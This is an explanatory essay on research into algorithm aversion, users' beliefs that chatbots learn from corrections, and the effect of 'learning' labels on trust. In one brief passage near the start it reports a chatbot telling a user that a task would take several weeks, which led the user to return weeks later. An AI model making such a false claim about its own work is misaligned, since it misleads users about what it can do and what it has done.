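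In their final count, the researchers found only one case in which the user seemed to expect continuous training, compared with 20 in which the user seemed to expect web access. Even that case doesn't show whether the user expected the model to learn from feedback, because by this stage the researchers were looking only for requests to use the "latest" version of something, such as a software library. Someone who makes that request may believe that the model is up to date without believing that it learns from its users.

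Four other conversations are more relevant because the user seemed to expect the chatbot to have access to an earlier chat. One user asked it to go back to "the previous programming problem you solved" and round the answers to dollars and cents. The user made this request in 2023 or 2024 on the WildChat site, where the chatbot had no access to earlier chats. The same request could succeed on ChatGPT today.

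O'Brien and colleagues call all of these potential misconceptions because they could only infer what users believed. Someone may ask for the impossible just to see what happens. When three more of the researchers independently labelled some of the conversations, their agreement with the earlier labels was modest (between 0.43 and 0.50 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.67). Logs are also bound to miss most people who expect a correction to last, because a user who corrects a mistake, assumes the chatbot has learned from it and closes the window leaves no sign of that assumption in the text.

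Chatbots themselves can mislead people about this. One of the researchers knew of a chatbot that told a user a task would take several weeks. The user came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

### How the belief could affect trust

The best-documented effect is that people withhold private information, though this is based on what they told interviewers. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants filtered out important personal data before typing, and another erased anything that needed to be anonymous. The person who had wondered about relabelled chats worried that the company was using the data for training "from the very beginning." Willison had met people who refused to try chatbots because they didn't want to contribute to training. He thought this was rational, even though they were often mistaken about how quickly a model absorbs what people tell it.

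It is less clear that believing a chatbot learns makes people withhold information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who think the chatbot's memory ends with the conversation are more likely to reveal sensitive details. Yet the participant who filtered out personal data was one of those who held this view. Others feared scams, leaks or companies building profiles of them, all of which are possible with a chatbot that doesn't learn.

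Beliefs about where data go may affect trust in other ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through most of a hotel booking with both ChatGPT and Gemini, then draw the path their data took. Participants drew a simpler picture for ChatGPT, which relied on another company's booking service, than for Gemini, which relied on Google's own. They also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more. Wang and colleagues attribute the trust to the simpler picture, but people's existing opinions of Google could have contributed to both. This was trust in how a company handles personal data, which people can have even if they doubt the chatbot's answers.

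None of these studies tested whether users expect a corrected error to stay corrected. The closest evidence is the tools people ask for. In the Chinese interviews, one participant wanted "a correction mechanism," and another wanted a warning whenever new information conflicted with a stored memory, and a chance to accept or reject the change. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, describes a user who wanted to mark memories as outdated or incorrect. People who ask for such tools probably don't assume a correction will last. But they may be unusual, because interviewers had just been asking them about memory.

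The idea that people check a chatbot's answers less after correcting it is also only an inference. Checking less makes sense to someone who thinks the chatbot has now learned the subject, and it would be a mistake in the ferry example, where the error rate for new questions stays at 20 percent. But finding an error could just as easily make people more careful, as in algorithm aversion. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to record how often people check answers before and after correcting one, which none of these studies did.

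Users can check whether the program has kept a particular correction. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people read at least a summary of what the program has stored about them, which is better evidence than an apology from the program. If a traveller corrects a ferry time and the new time appears there, the program has kept it. To find out whether the program will use it, the traveller has to open a new conversation and ask again.

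## The belief that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes

Algorithm aversion can lead people to choose a less accurate human over an algorithm, especially after they see the algorithm err. For example, a traveller who catches a chatbot giving the wrong ferry time might go back to asking the hotel receptionist, even if the receptionist gets ferry times wrong more often. One proposed explanation is that people expect the receptionist to learn from a mistake and the program to repeat it, though either or both of these expectations could be wrong.

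### Where the explanation came from

Psychologists were comparing people with algorithms long before chatbots existed, and many of the algorithms were simple formulas. A formula for choosing graduate students might give a weight to an applicant's test score, grades and college's selectivity, then add up the weighted values. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes one from the University of Oregon. Its weights were fitted to past results, so it is a small example of machine learning. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings that professors later gave the students, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, but only 23 students had the ratings needed for this comparison.

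Formulas kept outperforming experts, and Dawes wanted to know why so few institutions used them. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor had tried one that distinguished neurosis from psychosis better than clinicians did, then dropped it on the grounds that it "made obvious errors." Dawes also listed the objections that readers and audiences raised. Dawes thought people remember experts' successes, want the future to be more predictable than it is, and feel that judging applicants by numbers is dehumanising. The list doesn't include the complaint that formulas cannot learn, although later papers cite Dawes for it.

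The belief that people improve with experience is easier to trace. Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, argues that employers resist tests and formulas because they think hiring can be almost perfectly accurate and that intuition gets better with practice. The article cites research in which experience did not improve the predictions of clinicians, judges, parole boards or auditors. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on the article, suggests that managers keep this belief because they often never find out how the candidates they rejected would have done, and so probably count those rejections as correct decisions.

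*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) lists both ideas among the reasons earlier writers had proposed, mostly from anecdotes, for people's reluctance to use algorithms. The researchers ran five experiments, with a total of 2,367 participants, to find out what causes this reluctance.

### Betting on a person or a model

In the first experiment, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and interview quality to predict how real past students had ranked among their classmates. The researchers told them that analysts had built a statistical model using the same facts about hundreds of past students.

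One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another group made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done. A third group saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw none. Every participant then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on 10 more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. They could not switch partway through.

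The other experiments varied this design. In two, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model and another participant.

| Experiment | Participants | What the forecast was about | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students' percentile | 22.1 | 26.6 |
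| 2 | 206 | Students' percentile | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410 | States' rank | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | 1,036 | States' rank | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 354 | Students' percentile | 22.0 | 26.6 |

In every experiment, participants would have earned more on average by choosing the model. But in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen both the model's and the human's results, although 83 percent of them had seen the model do better. Seeing the human make mistakes did not reliably make people less likely to choose the human.

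The size of the effect varied a lot. The correlation between seeing the model perform and rejecting it works out at 0.38 in the first experiment, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments, where the model's lead was much larger. These figures compare people who saw both sets of results with people who hadn't seen the model's. In experiment 3a, the difference was no longer statistically significant when Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the people who had seen the model win.

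Part of the loss of confidence was justified. In two experiments, the researchers asked participants how often each forecaster would come within 5 percentiles of the truth. The bonuses show how often each one did.

| Forecaster | Estimate by people who saw no results | Estimate by people who saw only this forecaster's results | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, experiment 1 | 47% | 28% | 18% |
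| Participants themselves, experiment 1 | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| Model, experiment 4 | 53% | 38% | 18% |
| Another participant, experiment 4 | 45% | 37% | 14% |

People who had seen no results expected the model to do much better than the human. Those who had seen a forecaster's results gave the two almost the same score, and were still too optimistic about both. So seeing the model's errors made people expect almost no lead over the human, though it didn't convince them that the model was terrible. The model did have a lead, but a smaller one than people who had seen no results expected.

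Across the five experiments, most participants who were equally confident in the human's and the model's forecasts bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model's results. Something besides expected accuracy must have influenced their choice. One possible reason is a belief that people learn better than models do.

### Who people think learns better

In experiments 2 to 4, participants also compared the human and the model on particular abilities, using a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better).

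| Ability | Range of average scores |
|---|---|
| Learning from mistakes | 3.67–3.91 |
| Getting better with practice | 3.63–3.85 |
| Finding underappreciated candidates | 3.74–4.04 |
| Avoiding obvious mistakes | 2.55–2.68 |
| Weighing information consistently | 2.05–2.49 |

Participants thought the human was better at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. In experiment 4 the human was a stranger, so participants weren't only flattering themselves. But the scores don't show that people believe algorithms cannot learn at all, because someone who chose 4 might think that both can learn and that the human does it better. Participants answered after placing their bets, so those who had bet on the human may have been justifying their choice. Dietvorst and colleagues called these questions purely exploratory.

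The participants themselves learned very little from their mistakes. In experiment 2, where everyone saw both sets of results, people's average error was 29.1 percentiles over the 15 practice forecasts and 28.6 over the 10 that counted. The model's error was 22.6 both times. So after 15 rounds of feedback, people's error had fallen by about half a percentile and was still six percentiles higher than the model's. Real admissions officers get far more practice, but they have to wait years to find out how students did.

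Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that researchers might reduce algorithm aversion by convincing people "that models can learn or that humans cannot."

### Showing people an algorithm that improves

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tried the first of these suggestions. They ran seven preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance. They conclude that people avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes as humans can. Drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn made people trust it more and choose it more often. The paper came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, so its participants had probably had less contact than people today with products advertised as able to learn.

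Walsh, in *Building Trust with the Algorithms in Our Lives*, describes one of the experiments. Participants chose whether a trained psychologist or an algorithm would be better at evaluating someone's personality. About 75 percent of those who got no further information chose the psychologist. Others were shown identical performance records for the psychologist and the algorithm. Each was right 60 percent of the time in the first three months, 70 percent by six months and 80 percent over the first year. Of this group, 66 percent chose the algorithm.

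A few lines of text raised the algorithm's share from about 25 percent to 66 percent. According to Walsh, people also came to prefer an improving algorithm to a human for choosing the best artwork or finding someone a romantic partner.

It's less clear that the algorithm's learning persuaded them. The record showed that the algorithm improved, but also that it was exactly as accurate as a trained psychologist, which many people may not have expected. Researchers could separate these two explanations by showing people a record in which both advisers were right 70 percent of the time all year. If most people still chose the psychologist, that would suggest the improvement had persuaded those who saw the original record. If most switched to the algorithm, that would suggest people had mainly needed to hear that it was accurate.

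The advisers' identical results also don't justify a preference as high as 66 percent. People might have expected the algorithm to keep improving after the psychologist had reached a limit.

### What mediation and moderation can prove

Reich and colleagues support their explanation with two kinds of evidence, mediation and moderation.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of one thing's effect on another occurs through a third, such as a belief. As an invented example, suppose that showing people an improving record raises their rating of the algorithm's ability to learn by 1 point. Suppose also that, among people who saw the same record, the share who choose the algorithm is 15 percentage points higher for each extra point in that rating. The estimated effect through the belief is then 1 × 15 = 15 percentage points.

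The second number is the weak part because researchers can decide at random who sees the record, but can only observe how people's beliefs relate to their choices. Someone who likes computers might rate the algorithm as a good learner and also choose it, without the belief causing the choice. The timing of the questions matters too. Dietvorst and colleagues used mediation to argue that seeing the model err lowers confidence in it, which leads people to reject it. But they measured confidence after people had made their choice, so some participants may have reported low confidence because they had just rejected the model.

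Moderation evidence shows whether an effect gets weaker or stronger when researchers change the circumstances. If people avoid algorithms because they think algorithms can't learn, they should avoid an algorithm less when researchers tell them that it learns. If researchers randomly assign who gets this information, a drop in avoidance shows that the information changed people's choices. It doesn't show which belief changed, because a record of improvement could affect beliefs about the algorithm's accuracy as well as its ability to learn. Mediation evidence helps because it can show that ratings of learning moved along with the choices. Together, the two methods make a decent case that the belief that algorithms can't learn contributes to algorithm aversion, but they don't show that it is the main cause.

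### Whether it matters that an algorithm can't learn

The belief is correct for a fixed model but not for one that developers retrain. The statistical models in the 2015 experiments had learned from past data before participants used them. The airline model, for instance, used figures from 2006 to 2010 to predict 2011. The models stayed fixed during the experiments, so participants who thought the model wouldn't learn from its mistakes were right.

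But the people in these experiments couldn't learn from their mistakes during the paid forecasts either. They got no feedback during the 10 forecasts, and in the airline experiments they were paid for only one. So whether humans or models learn better was irrelevant to the bet.

Outside the laboratory, a person who learns can overtake a fixed model, but this may take a long time. Suppose each handles 100 cases a month. The model always gets 10 wrong, while the person starts with 20 errors and makes one fewer every month. Over the first ten months, the person makes 155 errors and the model makes 100. Their error rates match in the eleventh month, but their total errors don't match until the twenty-first, and only if the person keeps improving at the same pace and makes no errors that month. Anyone choosing between them needs to know the two error rates first, and then how fast either is falling.

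A formula can even predict better than people without having learned anything. Dawes also tested a version of the Oregon formula that weighted test scores, grades and college selectivity equally, instead of using weights fitted to past students. Its scores correlated 0.48 with the professors' later ratings, compared with 0.38 for the fitted formula and 0.19 for the committee.

Some errors provide no information that could improve later predictions. Highhouse argues that much of what determines success in a job is unknowable at the time of hiring. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. The best forecaster always predicts heads and is wrong on 30 percent of tosses. A forecaster who responds to every mistake by predicting whatever came up last looks more willing to learn, but is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and so is wrong on 42 percent of tosses.

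Distrust is reasonable when the cause of an error will persist. If a fixed model misreads a certain style of handwriting, it will probably misread the next letter in that style, while a clerk who hears about the mistake may read it correctly. Somebody with calibrated trust would give those letters to the clerk and the rest to the model. Participants in the 2015 experiments couldn't divide the work this way because they had to choose one forecaster for everything.

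### Other explanations for the harsh reaction

People may judge algorithms harshly because they expect them to be nearly perfect. In experiment 3b, participants who had seen no results expected the model to get the exact rank of 30.4 out of 50 states, but it got 6.0. They expected to get 16.7 themselves, but people actually got 2.2. Participants who had watched the model lowered their estimate for it to about 15.

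Dietvorst and colleagues found evidence against one version of this idea, that people bet on a human because they think a human is more likely to make a perfect forecast. Participants in every group thought the model was more likely to be perfect. Even among those who thought the model was more likely to be perfect than they were, 63 percent chose it if they hadn't seen its results and 55 percent if they had. People may have been disappointed by the model's performance, but when participants in experiment 3a rated it against their expectations, those who had watched it gave average scores close to the middle of the scale.

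Some people may dislike giving up control. Participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although these bets were made in separate experiments. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports three studies in which people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This result also fits the explanation about learning, since someone who thinks an algorithm can't correct itself has good reason to want to correct it.

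People may also get too little information to judge an algorithm fairly. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes research suggesting that when people ignore an algorithm's recommendation, they miss the chance to see whether it was right. A bad first impression could then last indefinitely. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, a preprint with 1,351 participants, finds that people favour whichever option is better most of the time, even if it is worse on average. They would therefore favour a person over an algorithm that is usually slightly less accurate but avoids disastrous errors.

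People do not always prefer humans to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing one err. In their own experiments, Logg and colleagues found that people preferred advice from algorithms for a variety of estimates and forecasts. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, tried to separate doubts about an algorithm's ability from a plain dislike of using one. Participants who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour the human-written ones.

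Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, propose that people are harsh on whatever isn't the usual way of doing things. They gave 1,199 Americans one of two invented scenarios. In the first, a college tested either its admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, and whichever it tested missed 16 of the 30 students who later dropped out with poor results. In the second, a company tested either a person or an algorithm on loudspeakers, and whichever it tested missed 12 of the 30 faulty ones.

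The researchers also told participants which method was the convention, describing it as 10 years old, used by 85 percent of the industry and essential to the organisation. Participants then recommended a human or an algorithm for the future, and the table shows how many chose the one that had just made the errors.

| Scenario | Usual method | Stuck with the human who erred | Stuck with the algorithm that erred |
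|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

When the algorithm was the usual method, people no longer favoured the human, and in the loudspeaker scenario they favoured the algorithm. Their judgement of the errors changed less, and they still rated the algorithm's errors as worse than the human's. On a 6-point scale of seriousness and concern, the gap in the admissions scenario was 0.78 points when humans were the convention and 0.31 when algorithms were. In the loudspeaker scenario, it shrank from 0.69 to 0.23.

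The decisions were hypothetical, and Tariq and colleagues did not preregister either study. Participants knew nothing about the untested method's accuracy, so they might reasonably have taken its use by 85 percent of the industry as a sign that it worked. They might also have assumed that someone had improved a 10-year-old system since its introduction. The researchers didn't ask whether participants thought the algorithm could learn, so presenting it as the convention may have worked partly by changing that belief.

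## Advisers that improve and algorithms labelled as learning

Reich and colleagues persuaded people to choose an algorithm by showing them a record of its improvement, but the record also showed that it was as accurate as a trained psychologist. *Watch Me Improve*, published by Berger, Adam and colleagues in December 2020, came closer to separating improvement from accuracy. Its experiment compared an adviser that got better with one that was fairly good all along, and made the two equally accurate in the last practice round, just before people decided how much to rely on them.

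### Forecasting calls to a call centre

Berger and colleagues recruited people in the United States through an online job site and analysed data from 452 of them. Participants imagined they managed a call centre and estimated how many calls would come in on particular days. They knew an average day brought 5,000 calls, and they saw six facts about each day, such as recent sales and whether a promotion was running. After eight practice forecasts, they made a ninth for a bonus, which increased with accuracy up to twice their basic pay.

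Everyone got advice on the ninth forecast from either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software." Both advisers were fictitious and gave the same numbers. A third of the participants had not seen their adviser's advice before this forecast. The others had seen it in every practice round, followed by the correct answer.

Some of these participants had a steady adviser, whose error stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 percent. Others had an adviser whose error started at 12 percent, reached 5.5 percent by the fourth round and fell to 4.5 percent by the eighth. The introductions were the same for steady and improving advisers, so participants had to notice the improvement themselves.

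To measure reliance, the researchers asked for a first estimate, showed the advice and then let participants revise. The "weight of advice" is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 60, receives advice of 80 and settles on 70 has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5, or 50 percent. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The weight is above 1 if the person goes past the advice and below 0 if they move away from it.

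The measure can give extreme values when the first estimate is already close to the advice. Someone who starts at 78, receives advice of 80 and ends at 88 gets a weight of 5. Some researchers cap such values, but Berger and colleagues kept them unchanged. In a group of 70, replacing one typical weight of 0.4 with a weight of 5 would raise the average by almost 0.07.

| Adviser | What participants saw in practice | People | Average weight of advice |
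|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No advice | 68 | 58.0% |
| Software | No advice | 83 | 74.6% |
| Human | Steady errors | 72 | 64.2% |
| Software | Steady errors | 70 | 39.9% |
| Human | Shrinking errors | 70 | 54.9% |
| Software | Shrinking errors | 89 | 63.6% |

People showed no general aversion to software. Those who had never seen its forecasts relied on it more than on the human expert, though the difference could be chance. Those who had watched it make steady errors relied on it 35 points less than those who hadn't, while the same errors didn't seem to reduce reliance on the human. People relied on software that improved 24 points more than on software whose errors stayed steady, and about as much as on a human who improved, with no reliable difference between the two.

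Berger and colleagues conclude that improvement offsets the damage done by visible errors. But reliance on the improving software was still 11 points below reliance on software that nobody had seen in action, and they don't report testing that gap. The other estimates are also imprecise. For example, improvement increased reliance on the software by 33 points more than it increased reliance on the human, but the standard error was 16 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 64.

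### Why the improving software did better

People might rely more on an algorithm that learns for at least three reasons: it has recently performed better, they expect it to improve further, or they like the word "learning." This experiment didn't use the word, which leaves recent performance and expectations.

Berger and colleagues argue that the advisers' performance can't explain the result. The improving adviser had a larger average error over the eight rounds (6.3 percent, against 5.5 percent for the steady one) and the same error in the last round. But it was more accurate in rounds five to seven. Someone judging by the last four forecasts would have seen an average error of about 4.8 percent from the improving adviser and more than 5 percent from the steady one.

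The results for the human adviser count somewhat against this explanation. The improving human had exactly the same recent lead, yet people relied on the improving human no more than on the steady one. The researchers reasoned that people may already assume an expert learns, so improvement changes their opinion only of software. This fits the averages, but the researchers didn't ask participants what they expected the adviser to do next. Participants also had little reason to expect much more improvement, since the error had fallen by only 0.1 points in the last round.

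More reliance wasn't necessarily better, either. In an earlier test, 248 participants' own forecasts were off by 5.5 percent on average, the same as the steady adviser's. If two forecasters are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, it is best to average their estimates, giving the advice a weight of 50 percent. When their accuracy differs, the best weight for the advice is a² / (a² + b²), where a is the person's typical error and b is the adviser's.

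By this standard, people who saw steady errors gave the software about 10 points too little weight and the human about 14 points too much, so the group that looked averse to algorithms was slightly closer to the best weight than the group that took the same advice from a person. For an adviser whose error has settled at 4.5 percent, the best weight is 5.5² / (5.5² + 4.5²), or about 60 percent, and people gave the improving software 63.6 percent. These are group averages, though, and an average of 50 percent could mean that half the people ignored the advice and half copied it.

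### Steady records and rising ones

Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, controlled for recent performance more cleanly. They compared a steady record, such as 7 out of 10 throughout, with one that rose from 4 to 7. The rising record was never better than the steady one, so anyone who preferred it must have had a reason other than recent performance.

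Of their 905 participants, all from the United Kingdom, 59 only rated tattoos for a pilot study and 52 judged only human workers. The other 794 took part in three experiments in which each person judged either humans or AI systems. They moved a slider, which the researchers scored from 1 to 10, to show how strongly they would recommend a candidate for a job. This does not measure reliance, because nobody had to act on what the AI produced.

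In Experiment 1, which coincided with ChatGPT's release, 208 people compared photographs of early and recent tattoos. In the scenario, a friend with a tattoo studio was thinking of hiring the artist or buying the AI machine that made them. In Experiment 2, 195 people saw graphs of performance in sales, logistics, law and tattoo design. In Experiment 4, 391 people judged only tattoo designers, using either photographs or graphs.

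Readers can use the published coefficients to calculate how much an improving record helped each kind of candidate and how far humans stayed ahead. All figures are in points on the 10-point scale.

| Experiment | AI's gain from a rising record | Human's gain from a rising record | Human's lead, steady records | Human's lead, rising records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.95 | −1.29 | 0.33 | −0.01 |
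| 2 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.43 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 0.57 |

The human's lead was smaller for rising records in all three experiments. The difference was 0.34 points in Experiment 1, which was not statistically significant, 0.69 in Experiment 2 and 1.18 in Experiment 4. When Milczarski and colleagues pooled the three, the difference was 0.79 points (confidence interval 0.29 to 1.28). They report no sign that the effect varied between experiments, which is odd, because the confidence intervals for Experiments 1 and 4 don't overlap.

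The paper's title overstates its results. In Experiment 4, humans with rising records kept a lead of about 0.1 points when people saw photographs but about 1.1 when they saw graphs. The photograph result also depends partly on a decision the researchers made afterwards to move one pair of tattoos from the steady group to the rising group, because participants thought the recent tattoo was clearly better.

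In Experiment 1, participants preferred steady records to rising ones. The AI machine with a rising record scored about a point lower than the one that had been good from the start. The human's lead over the machine disappeared only because the human's score fell even more. Advertising a machine's progress by showing its bad early tattoos therefore seems a poor way to sell it. Milczarski and colleagues suggest that people value consistency in tattoo design because tattoos are permanent.

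In Experiment 2, by contrast, people rated the AI with a rising record almost a point higher than the steady AI, although it had never performed better. The obvious explanation is that they expected it to keep improving, but the researchers didn't ask about this. The 52 people who judged human workers did attribute rising records mostly to learned skill. They rated them 7.7 on a scale from 1 (innate talent) to 10 (learned skill), compared with 5.5 for steady records, but nobody rated AI on this scale.

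### The label without the record

None of this tests the word "learning" itself. In Experiment 1, Milczarski and colleagues gave everyone who judged an AI a definition that mentioned learning, whether the AI's record was steady or rising. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) tested the word more directly by labelling some algorithms as "learning". In its five studies, 1,167 participants had a financial incentive and could use algorithms or take their advice in financial or healthcare tasks.

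People used algorithms labelled as learning more than unlabelled ones. Once the advice passed a certain level of accuracy, further gains in accuracy also increased the use of labelled algorithms more. The label seems to have made people respond more strongly to accurate advice, so they didn't treat it as a substitute for accuracy.

Comparing an algorithm labelled as "learning" with an unlabelled one can't show why the label works. "Learning" implies that the algorithm will become more accurate, but it also sounds sophisticated, and "advanced" might have worked just as well.

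A test with a system that never changed gave a less encouraging result for marketers. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked 107 people to check a face detector's work on three rounds of 30 photographs. The detector was fake. The researchers had prepared its results by hand, and 80 percent were correct in every round. They told some participants that the system would use their feedback to update itself between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds for the supposed update. They told the others that their answers would go to researchers for quality control.

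People in the first group leaned towards believing the story, rating their agreement with "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7 on average. But they didn't trust the system reliably more than the other group did, or think it more accurate. The experiment had four versions with about 27 people in each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The kind of task may explain why the "learning" label worked in one paper and the story about updates didn't in the other. Anyone can see whether a box surrounds a face, so participants could judge the detector without considering how it worked. People can't immediately check a financial forecast, so they may give more weight to a label.

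People may trust a system less if they have to correct its mistakes themselves, even when it improves. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an earlier version of the face experiment, in which 153 people used a detector whose accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent, stayed at 80 or fell from 90 to 70. Participants who redrew the boxes, believing that the system would learn from their corrections, trusted it less than those who only marked each result right or wrong, whether or not it improved. The researchers suspect that fixing an error makes it easier to remember.

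People can also see improvement where there is none. In two further experiments in the 2026 paper, with 144 and 94 people, a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It was right 80 percent of the time in each of three rounds, yet participants' estimates of its accuracy rose, even among those who had no reason to think the program was updating. If a company falsely claimed its product was learning, customers might therefore think they had seen it improve.

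Of these studies, *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* best separates improvement from recent performance, and *Preventing algorithm aversion* best tests the label. None isolates the expectation of future improvement. Researchers could do this by varying when the decision takes effect, because people who expect a tool to keep improving have more reason to choose it for next year than for today. They could show everyone the same performance record, call the tool "learning," "advanced" or neither, and ask people whether they would choose it for today and for next year. If people preferred the "learning" tool only for next year, they would probably be responding to expected improvement, but if they preferred it equally for both, the word would probably appeal to them for some other reason.

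### When a "learning" label is fair

Berger and colleagues advise developers to show users how a system has improved, for instance by comparing its advice with earlier advice or publishing regular reports. When the system has actually improved, this corrects any mistaken belief that it is a fixed program. If the reports include error rates, users can also judge how good the system is now.

The label "learning" is much vaguer on its own. Engineers build almost every modern AI model through machine learning, so a company could accurately call a fixed model a "learning algorithm" because of how it was trained, while customers assumed that it would keep improving. They might even mistake its responsiveness for learning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a thermostat responds to changes in temperature through a rule that may never change, so responsiveness isn't enough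 to show learning. A chatbot that takes in a correction during a conversation isn't necessarily learning either.

Some claims about learning are false. The SEC (2024), the US regulator of financial markets, took action against Delphia, an investment adviser that had claimed to use its clients' data to "make our artificial intelligence smarter." The regulator found that Delphia didn't have the AI capabilities it described. The firm agreed to pay a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

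Labelling a fixed model as "learning" doesn't change its accuracy, so any extra reliance must come from the label. Whether that reliance makes people's estimates worse depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a person's own estimates are typically off by 5, and the label raises the weight they give to the model's advice from 40 to 60 percent. If the person's errors are unrelated to the model's, the typical error of the final estimate is √[((1 − w) × 5)² + (w × b)²], where w is the weight given to the advice and b is the model's typical error.

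| Tool's typical error | Final error at a weight of 40% | Final error at a weight of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Someone who gives the worst tool's advice a weight of 40 percent does no better than they would alone, and labelling the tool as learning makes them do worse than that. With the best tool, the label helps even if it is false. A true label can also do harm if the tool is learning but isn't any good yet.

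Falsely labelling a good tool as learning might encourage people who underuse it to use it more, but it would also give them wrong expectations about particular errors. A clerk who believes that a fixed model is learning might keep giving it a style of handwriting it always misreads, expecting it to improve soon. The company could encourage use honestly by publishing the tool's error rate instead.

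The case for encouraging people to rely more on algorithms has also weakened in some areas. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on forecasting share prices in which participants would pay more for an algorithm's advice than for advice from financial experts or peers, although the algorithm's advice was no more accurate. These participants needed to be more sceptical of the algorithm, and a "learning" label would probably have made them less so.

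Users often can't tell whether an algorithm labelled as learning deserves the label. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent. When they didn't see the correct answers, the figures were 38 and 48 percent. People who can't tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong are unlikely to notice whether an adviser has improved.

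Customers don't always want a product that learns. The University of Lucerne's *Consumer preferences for AI-driven products* describes research from 2023 in which people favoured highly adaptive algorithms for products that can respond in many ways, such as voice assistants. For a smart door lock, they favoured less adaptive algorithms, which they saw as more predictable.

A more useful label would give the tool's error rate on recent cases, the date its model last changed and whether the model will change again before the next release. This would help both people who think the tool can never improve and those who think it improves every time they correct it. None of these studies tested such a label, and people may not pay much attention to it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI was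 adapting word puzzles to them when no AI was involved. Participants expected to do better, but their error rates didn't change. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), researchers told some participants that an AI would make them worse at a task, but their expectations stayed high.

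## How the words used for a system change reactions to its errors

A "learning" label can encourage people to use a tool, but when the tool makes a mistake, they may judge it by what the label led them to expect. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, gave people identical forecasts that included one large error, telling some that the forecasts came from an "AI" system and others that they came from an "algorithmic" one. After the error, people trusted the "AI" system more. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found what looks like the opposite. People thought worse of a company whose algorithm had caused harm if they had read that the algorithm used machine learning.

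### From an error to a loss of trust

Candrian and Scherer explain their result through stability attributions, which are people's judgements that an error will recur. The idea comes from psychologist Bernard Weiner's 1985 attribution theory, which describes how people decide what caused an outcome.

Suppose a program predicts that a student will finish the first year with a grade average of 3.5, and the student gets 2.7. The user looks for a cause and judges its controllability, which is how much control the program had over it, and its stability, which is how likely it is to last. If the user decides that the program overrates everyone from small schools, the cause is stable, and the next student from a small school will get a bad forecast too. If the user thinks the student fell ill before the exams, the cause was temporary and the program had no control over it.

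Whether users think the cause of an error will last affects how many bad forecasts they expect in the future. Suppose a lasting cause would leave 50 percent of future forecasts bad, and a temporary one only 5 percent. Someone who is 60 percent sure that the cause will last expects 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5 = 32 percent of future forecasts to be bad. Someone who is only 30 percent sure expects 18.5 percent. Although both saw the same error, the first person has much more reason to stop trusting the program.

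Describing a system as self-learning should make people think its errors are less likely to have a lasting cause, because the system might correct itself. This reasoning holds only if the system adjusts between the error and the next forecast, which a fixed model doesn't do.

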